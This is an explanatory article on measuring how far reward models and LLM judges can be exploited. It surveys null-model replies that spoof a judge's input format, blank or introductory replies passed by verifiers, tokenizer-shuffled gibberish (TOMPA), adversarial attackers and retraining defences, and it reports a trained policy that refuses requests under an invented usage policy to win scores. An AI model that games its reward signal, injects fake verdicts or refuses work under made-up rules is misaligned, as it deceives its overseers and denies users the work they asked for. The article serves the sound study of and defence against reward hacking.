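| 3 | felicity | 4.469 | Freedom | 3.266 |
| 4 | love | 4.344 | LOVE | 3.250 |
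| 5 | love | 4.312 | LIFE | 3.203 |
| 6 | Love | 4.281 | .life | 3.000 |
| 7 | Love | 4.281 | CONNECTION | 2.969 |
| 22 | miracle | 3.859 | Peace | 2.156 |
| Last | a word for sexual violence | −9.625 | .assertFalse | −11.438 |

The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, but "pathologist" also scored low, at −9.250. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear too often in the rejected replies of the training data. Such errors could affect the exploit margin on other prompts, because they may lower the score of an honest answer that has to contain one of these words and make an exploit more rewarding by comparison.

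A third model from the same developer, GRM-Llama3-8B, gave high scores to stranger replies. Its second-highest score, just behind "LOVE", went to the end-of-text marker, which would look blank to a user. Two programming terms, ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException", ranked sixth and twentieth. The other models had only words in their top twenty, except for ".life" in GRM-Llama3.2-3B's.

### How far the models disagree

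The reward models' raw scores are on very different scales. Over the tokens in both vocabularies, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B averaged −30.4 and QRM-Llama3.1-8B averaged 16.6. The spread also differs, so a margin of 0.1 would be negligible for the Skywork model, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5, but more than three standard deviations for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

The reward models also ranked the tokens differently, and rankings don't depend on each model's scoring scale. Models with the same base model, developer or size tended to rank tokens more alike. The base model still had some influence after Christian and colleagues controlled for leaderboard rank, which suggests that reward models inherit quirks from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), also found significant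 differences in values among ten leading open reward models. An exploit that works on one reward model may therefore fail on another with a similar leaderboard score.

The 2025 study also tried two other wordings of the prompt. When "best" replaced "greatest", each model's scores were highly correlated with its scores for the original prompt. Replacing "greatest" with "worst" moved negative words up the rankings, as it should. But a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both the "best" and "worst" prompts.

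Christian and colleagues added each token's scores on the "best" and "worst" prompts, using only the tokens that both vocabularies share. Half of that sum is the average reward on the two prompts for a policy that always gives that token, so the token with the largest sum is the best constant reply to this pair. For nine of the ten models, it was an evasive word such as "subjective", "disputed" or "Depends". The exception was GRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked "EXISTS" first and "Belgium" fifth. If evading the question counts as failing the task, a policy limited to one of these constant replies gets the most reward from the other nine models by failing.

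Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The pattern was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "greatest", and in five after the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. A policy could gain a little reward by choosing a more common word, whether or not it was the better answer.

### The gap between scores and human judgement

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The researchers used each reward model to score every item as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest "thing, person, or concept". Many items have several words, but the list is finite, so the top score is again an exact maximum.

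The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of items and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Two reward models had an average tau of 0.55, so they agreed on about 78% of pairs. A reward model and the human ranking had an average tau of 0.29, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, a reply that people ranked 59th. The top-ranked reply for GRM-Llama3-8B was "Sports bra", which people ranked 2,167th, and for ArmoRM it was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which people ranked 3,997th. People ranked "Universe" first, and its average rank among the models was 320.

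Some of this gap comes from how the human ranking was collected rather than from errors in the models. The site's users are volunteers and probably unrepresentative, they see pictures, and ranking one thing above another differs slightly from naming the greatest thing ever. The human ranking is a rough substitute for true reward, but it comes from people rather than another model.

### Removing the legitimate answers

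The ceiling for the one-word prompt is the top score that remains after removing reasonable answers, such as "LOVE" and "freedom". Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens without marking any as failures, so somebody still has to decide which ones fail. The four example definitions of failure below do not come from the study, but are applied to its ranking for GRM-Llama3.2-3B.

| What counts as failing | Highest failing reply | Ceiling | Best honest reply | Margin |
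|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and other non-words, with ".life" accepted as "life" | below the top 22 | at most 2.156 | freedom, 3.359 | at most −1.203 |
| Code and other non-words, including ".life" | .life | 3.000 | freedom, 3.359 | −0.359 |
| The same, plus words in capitals | LOVE | 3.250 | freedom, 3.359 | −0.109 |
| Anything outside the five items that people rank highest | freedom | 3.359 | LOVE, 3.250 | +0.109 |

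The first two rows differ only in how they treat one full stop, but this changes the ceiling by at least 0.844. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the margin of −0.359 implies that 41% of people would prefer ".life" to "freedom", which is hard to believe. The last row uses the EloEverything ranking, where "Love" is fifth and "freedom" is not in the top five. This standard is harsh for a question with no right answer, and it is the only one of the four that makes the margin positive.

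Other models give different results under the same definitions. If words in capitals count as failing, GRM-Gemma2-2B has a ceiling of 4.594, set by "LOVE", and its best honest reply is "felicity" at 4.469, so the margin is positive. ArmoRM has a positive margin on the EloEverything list even under a mild standard that fails only the lower half of the human ranking, because the book it scores highest is in that half and outscores every item in the upper half.

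On the narrowest definition, where only blank replies and non-words fail, the margin is negative for all ten models. This is good news, but it covers only one prompt, which is unusual because a single word can answer it properly. A request for a working program or a summary of an article needs a longer reply, so nearly every one-token reply fails and the top score is the ceiling or very close to it. Calculating the margin then requires only one more score, that of an honest full-length answer. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scoring every one-token reply to 1,000 such prompts would take 128 million scores. The exhaustive study used only prompts requesting one word.

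### Two tokens already make 16 billion replies

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible replies by the size of the vocabulary. The times below assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a system that scores 10,000 replies a second.

| Length of reply | Number of replies | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 19 days |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 6,600 years |
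| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | about 850 million years |

A well-funded laboratory could score every two-token reply to a few prompts. Scoring every three-token reply is out of reach, and typical chatbot replies are hundreds of tokens long. Scoring only the extensions of the best one-token replies would save time but no longer guarantee the exact maximum, because a token that scores badly alone may score well next to another.

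For the same prompt and definition of failure, the one-token ceiling is a lower bound on the ceiling for any longer limit, such as 100 tokens, because the longer limit still allows every one-token reply. This does not hold for a policy that must write exactly two tokens, since adding a second token can lower the score. Longer replies can also score above the one-token ceiling, and measuring it does not reveal exploits that work only at great length.

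Christian and colleagues showed how far longer replies can score above the best one-token reply by searching for them with GRM-Gemma2-2B. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had designed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a string of filler, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries the promising ones and repeats. The length stays fixed, and the highest score found is only a lower bound on the maximum.

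For the "greatest thing" prompt, the best three-token reply found scored 9.445, against 4.594 for the best single token, "LOVE". The reply combined the word "LIFE" with the asterisks that mark bold type. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference predicts that 99% of people would prefer it to "LOVE". The reply still answers the question, so it raises the maximum reward obtainable without performing the task only if odd formatting counts as failing. But the best single-token score was clearly a poor estimate of what three tokens could score.

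The researchers then removed the words "in one word" from the prompt and searched for longer replies. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the reward model gave a score of 7.523 to a string that began "PHD HERE Never measurable" and ended "This famous response WINS!" The string doesn't name anything, so it fails the task on almost any definition. The maximum reward for failing the task on that prompt is therefore at least 7.523. The study does not report the score of an honest answer to the same prompt, so it is unknown whether the exploit would score higher.

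## A constant reply scored by language-model judges

A reply fixed before the prompt arrives cannot respond to it. If the reply also has no useful content, it fails every task, and nobody has to read the outputs to confirm this. Its average score is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling that needs no human labelling:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat r(x,y_0)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y \in F(x)} \hat r(x,y)\Big]$$

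Here $y_0$ is the constant reply, and the right-hand side is the ceiling. The bound holds only if $y_0$ fails on every prompt. A constant "no" correctly answers some yes-or-no questions, and a constant refusal is the right response to a dangerous request.

Researchers have mostly run this check on language-model judges.

### How a judge compares two responses

AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo receives the instruction and two responses in random order, one from the tested model and one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline scores 50% against itself, so the benchmark has a built-in reference score for a model that performs the intended task.

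The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, raised the baseline model's win rate from 50% to 64.3% by asking it for as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9% by asking it to be concise. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{tested model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(a + b\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta/s\big) + c\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

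Here $a$ is the tested model's general quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. After this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked to be concise or detailed. The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots.

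### The null models of 2024

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. They first had ChatGPT write dozens of replies that praised themselves or asked to be chosen. These replies all had win rates below 1% with the AlpacaEval judge, so a designer who tried only them might have thought the judge was safe.

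Zheng and colleagues then wrote a reply that exploits the format of the judge's input. The judge receives the instruction and both responses in one block of text, separated only by formatting. The reply imitates this formatting and supplies a fake comparison, which the judge evaluates instead of the real one. Because the order of the responses varies, they designed the reply to win from either position. The reply, written by hand, had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%.

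Random search, which requires only the ability to query the judge, improved the constant reply further. The researchers put a string of tokens in front of the reply, changed some of them at random, and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model across several instructions. They treated the benchmarks' instructions as private and searched on a public dataset, using ten instructions for AlpacaEval, eight for Arena-Hard-Auto and four for MT-Bench.

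| Reply | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Constant, with random search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified honest model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

Arena-Hard-Auto compares responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench has the judge score each response on its own. The same GPT-4 Turbo model judged the responses on all three benchmarks. The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error, and its MT-Bench score covers only the first turn of each conversation.

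AlpacaEval's raw win rate is a better estimate of the ceiling than its length-controlled win rate, because the raw rate averages the judge's actual outputs. The length-controlled figure is almost ten points higher because the reply is short, and the regression adds the wins that a longer reply would supposedly have had. On raw win rate, the exploit beats the baseline's 50% by 26.9 points and the best verified model by 25.6 points.

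Zheng and colleagues also tested two defences, and neither worked. The first was to keep the judge's real prompt secret and publish only paraphrases. They searched for a reply using four paraphrases, with Meta's Llama-3-8B as the judge, and the reply they found still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the official prompt. The second was a filter that rejects text to which a small language model assigns low probability. A threshold that let every baseline response through also let through the handwritten reply.

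A leaderboard that rejected any model giving the same reply 805 times would block this submission but leave the judge's weakness in place. Zheng and colleagues also attached their exploit to ordinary answers from GPT-3.5, so that every reply was different, and their search raised that model's win rate above 90%.

### Near-empty replies accepted as correct answers

A judge that is given the correct answer should be harder to fool. Some developers use a language model as a verifier in reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions. The model receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and checks whether the response matches the reference.

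Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in such verifiers when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the verifier kept passing them. They then tested ten fixed replies on five sets of questions. Four replies were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were introductory words or phrases in several languages. None contained an answer, so every pass was a false positive.

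| Verifier | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for this job | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained for this job | 1.1% | 11.5% |
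| Master-RM-7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column bounds the ceiling, because a policy would use the reply that works best. LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A policy that attempted those problems would need a pass rate above 95% to earn as much. General-Verifier's low average is misleading, because one phrase passes on 87% of the same problems.

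Scores for blank replies need to be reported separately, because a judge may handle blanks unusually. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical responses, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text, but picked a winner in all 80 trials where both responses were empty or contained only spaces. If a system rejects empty responses before they reach the judge, a high score for a blank is not evidence of the maximum reward a policy could obtain from that system without doing the task.

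Larger verifiers were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined few false positives with good accuracy, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models had more false positives. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes this kind of failure to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, a tendency it describes as stronger in larger models. One experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial. Many responses to general questions also cannot be graded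 without seeing the question.

Letting the verifier reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. None of the ten test replies was among the fragments. The resulting verifier, Master-RM-7B, agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. Most of its resistance seems to come from the original data, because Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model without the fragments, already had an average rate of 1.1%. Master-RM's near-zero rates were measured on ten replies known to fool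 other verifiers, so a search aimed at Master-RM itself could find a reply that does better.

### Judges from 2026

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) ran searches of this kind against seven newer models. In each of seven rounds, an attacking language model proposed a fixed text and then learned how often the text succeeded on 20 questions. The researchers ran 18 searches for each judge and prompt, then tested the best text from each search on 60 other questions. The table gives the average success rate of those 18 texts.

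| Judge | GSM8K, plain prompt | GSM8K, prompt with a warning | Arena-Hard v2, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 36% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 52% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 81% | 10% |

On GSM8K, the fixed text succeeds if the judge, which has the reference answer, marks it correct. The warning tells the judge that the response is untrusted and may be an attempt to manipulate the verdict.

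These averages understate the ceiling, which is at least as high as the best of the 18 results. For GPT-5.4 with the plain prompt, the results had a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 36 points. Because success rates can't be negative, a spread that wide is possible only if at least one text succeeded on about 70% of the questions. The exploit margin may still be negative, since a policy that already solves 95% of these problems would lose reward by switching to that text.

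Newer judges may still have the 2024 loophole, despite the low rates on Arena-Hard v2, where the judge compares the text with a real answer from OpenAI's o3-mini. Gros and Gleave's attackers had only seven rounds and did not know which position their text would occupy. A text that pushes the judge towards one fixed position can win only half the time, whereas Zheng and colleagues built their reply to win from either position. Gros and Gleave describe their attacks as "likely far from optimal" and make no claim about the worst case.

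Gros and Gleave's MT-Bench results depended heavily on the code that extracts the score from the judge's text. The benchmark's standard code takes the first score it finds, so an exploit can succeed by getting the judge to repeat a high score early, even if its final verdict is low. When they repeated the searches with code that takes the last score, success rates were typically much lower.

### Exploits that change with the prompt

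A constant reply has to work on every input, so it usually scores below the ceiling. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4o as judge passed one introductory phrase on 53.6% of questions and another on 40.1%. A policy that picked whichever phrase worked on each question would pass on at least 53.6%, and on as many as 93.7% if GPT-4o never passed both phrases on the same question.

A policy can also write a new exploit for each prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Llama model against a judge that reasons before it scores. The trained model refuses the request, invents a usage policy that forbids it, and adds an assessment praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard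 v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

A second policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its outputs contain an answer, along with requirements that the user never set but the answer meets. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. Unlike a constant reply's score, the 86.2% is not a lower bound on the ceiling, because someone would have to read the answers to decide which fail.

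Testing a constant reply is therefore the easiest check to run, although it misses exploits of this kind. The ten near-empty replies require no search, and if a judge passes any one of them on half its questions, the maximum reward without performing the task is at least 0.5. Such a result does not show whether a policy would learn the same loophole in training.

### A patched judge is a new grader

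Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, the parser that reads the verdict, and serving software. Changing any of these produces a different judge. The 86.5% from 2024 therefore applies only to one GPT-4 Turbo checkpoint with one prompt, and it stops being a bound once the benchmark's maintainers change either.

When the judge changes, retesting the old reply is not enough to re-estimate the maximum win rate. Zheng and colleagues' handwritten reply for GPT-4 Turbo had length-controlled win rates of 2.9% with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. A new random search against each judge raised these rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. A designer who had switched from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-3-70B and retested only the old reply would have underestimated the maximum win rate by more than 90 points.

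Liu and colleagues rewrote their strongest judge's prompt several times to target the invented-policy exploit, but the judge still did not detect it. A designer can learn that a patch has failed only by measuring again after each change. In Gros and Gleave's set-up, the 18 searches and final tests for one judge under one prompt require about 3,600 judge calls and no human labels.

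## Training a model to find the reward model's highest scores

A constant reply tests one text on every prompt. A more thorough search trains a language model, the attacker, to write the highest-scoring reply it can for each prompt. The attacker writes several replies, the target reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, a researcher measures the attacker's average score on new prompts. If all its replies fail the task, that average is a lower bound on the ceiling:

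$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{adv}}(x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y \in F(x)} \hat r(x,y)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker.

Ensuring that every reply fails the task takes more care with a trained attacker than with a constant reply. An attacker that learns only from the score can also raise it by writing better answers, and a high score for a good answer is not evidence of how much reward a policy can get without performing the task. Researchers can either prevent the attacker from writing anything meaningful or check afterwards that its replies are bad.

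### Gibberish by design

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOMPA, a method that keeps the attacker's text from reaching the reward model in meaningful form. A language model produces text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. TOMPA applies a fixed substitution that changes which token each number stands for, so a fluent sentence from the attacker is nonsense by the time it reaches the reward model.

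They tried two substitutions. In the first, a mismatched vocabulary, they looked up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary, where the same number may stand for a fragment of code or part of a word in another language. In the second, a shuffled vocabulary, they used an attacker with the same vocabulary as the reward model and swapped the tokens according to one random permutation. Both substitutions stayed the same for all prompts and throughout training.

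Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that the attacker produces, and an ordinary chatbot almost never writes a page of gibberish. The substitution shuffles the vocabulary so that every reply is gibberish from the start, which gives training examples to reinforce. This changes where the search begins but leaves the set of possible replies, and therefore the maximum reward, essentially unchanged.

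For each prompt, the attacker writes eight replies, and the training algorithm compares each reply's score with those of the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and replies with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Subtracting the mean cancels any arbitrary constant that the reward model may add to every score for a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their units. Training the attacker requires only the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also removed the usual KL penalty, so the attacker could move any distance from its starting point to increase its reward.

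The training run used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens. One pass through these prompts requires 80,000 scores, fewer than scoring every one-token reply to a single prompt.

### The exploit margins

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The second was a model from the same series built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues tested each attack on 100 new prompts, with eight replies per prompt. For comparison, they scored one answer per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5 and replies made of 2,048 random tokens. The margins below are each row's average score minus GPT-5's.

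| Replies | Llama-based model: average | Margin | Beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average | Margin | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | 0 | – | +8.12 | 0 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −20.90 | 0% | −7.94 | −16.06 | 1.0% |
| Mismatched vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.16 | 97.6% | +16.86 | +8.74 | 97.9% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +26.30 | 100% | +14.81 | +6.69 | 92.9% |

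All four attacks gain reward by exploiting the reward model. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the gibberish, but it clearly fails the task. In one example, the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reply repeats a few programming terms, mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This reply scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

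For a margin of 26.30, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer GPT-5's answer to the gibberish about once in 260 billion comparisons. The formula is clearly useless for replies this unlike the ones people compared.

The two reward models score on different scales, so their margins can't be compared directly. Dividing each margin by the gap between the scores of GPT-5's answers and random tokens allows a rough comparison. The best attack's margin over GPT-5 is 1.26 times that gap on the Llama-based model and 0.54 times on the Qwen-based model. By this measure, the Llama-based model is much easier to exploit, at least with these attacks.

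The ceiling depends only on the best failing reply to each prompt, so the best of the attacker's eight replies gives a slightly stronger bound than the average. For the shuffled vocabulary on the Llama-based model, the best of eight averaged +44.54. GPT-5 had only one attempt per prompt, so it is fairer to compare it with the attacker's averages.

GPT-5 is also a low bar for honest work. Nobody had trained it to score well on these reward models, and a policy that learned to write good answers in the style they reward would probably score higher. The margin varies between prompts. GPT-5's dog story scored 13 points above its average, so the exploit's margin on that prompt was only 13.12, half the overall figure. With the Qwen-based model, there were six prompts out of 100 on which none of the eight shuffled-vocabulary replies beat GPT-5.

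### Random sampling misses the exploit

Testing the Llama-based reward model only on random tokens would have suggested that it reliably gives nonsense low scores. None of the 800 random replies scored higher than GPT-5's answer, and the best of eight averaged −2.33, only about one point above the mean. If these scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million random replies to a given prompt would still score around zero.

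The substitution alone did no better. Before training, the shuffled-vocabulary replies averaged −18.15, well below random tokens, and 9 of 800 beat GPT-5's answer. Training then raised the average by 62 points. The high-scoring replies are a tiny, unusual part of possible gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model's weakness is not a general tendency to score strange text highly.

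### The first attack was ten points short

On the Llama-based model, Zhang and colleagues' shuffled vocabulary scored 10.14 points higher than their mismatched vocabulary, which had scored about +34. The mismatched vocabulary attack had nearly doubled GPT-5's score and beaten it on almost every reply, so if they had stopped there, +34 might have looked like the limit.

The order was reversed on the Qwen-based model, where the mismatched vocabulary scored about two points higher. Each reward model may be weak against a different substitution, but the choice of attacker may matter as much. Both substitutions require a particular pairing of vocabularies, so the attacker was sometimes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sometimes Qwen3-8B. The Llama attacker produced the higher score against both reward models.

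Zhang and colleagues also used only one random permutation of the vocabulary for each reward model. A vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens has far too many permutations to try them all, and another one might start the search closer to a better exploit. The +44.54 is a valid lower bound on the maximum reward, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it is close to the maximum.

### Short replies did not predict long ones

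To test whether the repetitive fragments scored well on their own, Zhang and colleagues truncated the mismatched-vocabulary replies at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average. The average for longer pieces fluctuated at modest positive values and was still about +7 at 1,792 tokens, ten points below GPT-5. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was above +30.

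A designer who measured the scores up to 1,792 tokens and extended the trend would have concluded that this attack fails. The longest reply in the experiment was 2,048 tokens, and nobody has shown that the score stops rising there.

The +7 is not the maximum for replies of 1,792 tokens, however, because the attacker was trained only on the scores of complete replies, not on how the first 1,792 tokens scored by themselves. An attacker trained with a 1,792-token limit might score much higher.

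Zhang and colleagues take the jump as a sign that the reward depends on sequence length. The last 256 tokens may instead contain something that the reward model scores highly wherever it appears. Cutting a reply short also removes its ending, so this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Deleting 256 tokens from the middle would help, because the ending would stay in place.

### An attacker rewarded for disagreement

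In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) let the attacker write ordinary text and then checked whether its replies were bad. The attacker starts as the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model receives its text unchanged, so the search begins with fluent answers and the exploits it finds are mostly readable.

Rewarding such an attacker only for a high score works poorly. Bukharin and colleagues tried this by training a policy on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. It often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Their method, Adv-RM, instead looks for replies that the target scores well and a second reward model scores badly. With $R_1$ for the target's score and $R_2$ for the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacker's reward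 is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives to the starting chatbot's replies to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a reply below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Once a reply is above the threshold, the attacker earns more by lowering the second model's score, which has a weight $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

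After training, the researchers keep a reply only if its target score exceeds $T(x)$ and its disagreement $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting chatbot's replies. If the disagreement values of the starting chatbot's replies followed a bell curve, about one reply in 40 would exceed the disagreement threshold.

The method depends on both the threshold and the unequal weights. In a simulated version of the experiment, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts under a strict definition of success. With equal weights it succeeded on 16.4%. Without the threshold it never succeeded, probably because the attacker could then get plenty of reward by writing text to which both models gave low scores.

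Disagreement between reward models is only indirect evidence that a reply is bad. In the simulation, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and two smaller models were trained on its preferences. Disagreement between the smaller models had almost no correlation with the large model's score among the starting chatbot's replies (−0.05), but a strong negative one among the attacker's replies (−0.70). Strong disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but mild disagreement was almost useless for judging quality.

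### People checked the replies

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare the attacker's replies with ordinary ones. The annotators saw 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced each reply. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, also judged the same kind of comparison. An attack succeeds when the reward model scores the attacker's reply higher but the human or language-model judge prefers the ordinary one.

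| Target reward model | Success, human judgement | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Exploit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long reply |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

The policy trained only on the target's score succeeded in 18% to 24% of the human comparisons. The second reward model therefore strongly affects whether the search finds bad replies.

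As a judge, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that replies that fool the reward model may also fool the judges. A designer who relied on Llama 405B to identify failures would have discarded most of the real exploits and underestimated how often the attack worked.

A reply can also be worse than an ordinary one without failing the task. One that only repeats the prompt fails by any reasonable definition, but one without punctuation may still answer the question. The 79% for the largest model counts worse replies, so it includes an unknown share that do the task.

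Adv-RM is better at finding exploits than at measuring how high they can score. It weights the second model so heavily that lowering that model's score by one standard deviation adds as much to the attacker's reward as raising the target's score by about ten. The attacker therefore has little incentive to raise the target's score far above the threshold. The results show that bad replies can outscore typical ones, but the highest score found may be far below the maximum for readable text.

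The method also misses any exploit that both reward models overrate, since their scores would then agree. TOMPA uses only the target's score, so it does not have this limitation, but it cannot show what score readable text would get.

### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues used the exploits to improve the reward model. They paired each one with a better-than-average reply from the starting chatbot, labelled the exploit as the worse of the two, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it, and after two rounds of this process the attack no longer succeeded.

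Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. Its accuracy on RewardBench also rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it became more robust without getting worse at ordinary comparisons. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits reduced the benefit, possibly because the exploits were too similar to one another. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

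The attack stopped working after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence about the ceiling because the same attack supplied the extra training data. Few exploits may remain, or the remaining ones may be of a kind this attack does not search for. Bukharin and colleagues did not try the kind of gibberish that TOMPA produces, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on their own exploits to future work.

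In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well such protection carries over between attacks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model with four defences combined. The success rate of random edits fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of edits guided by the model's gradients from 95.3% to 64.7%. But an attack that swapped words for plausible alternatives, which none of the four defences targeted, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%.

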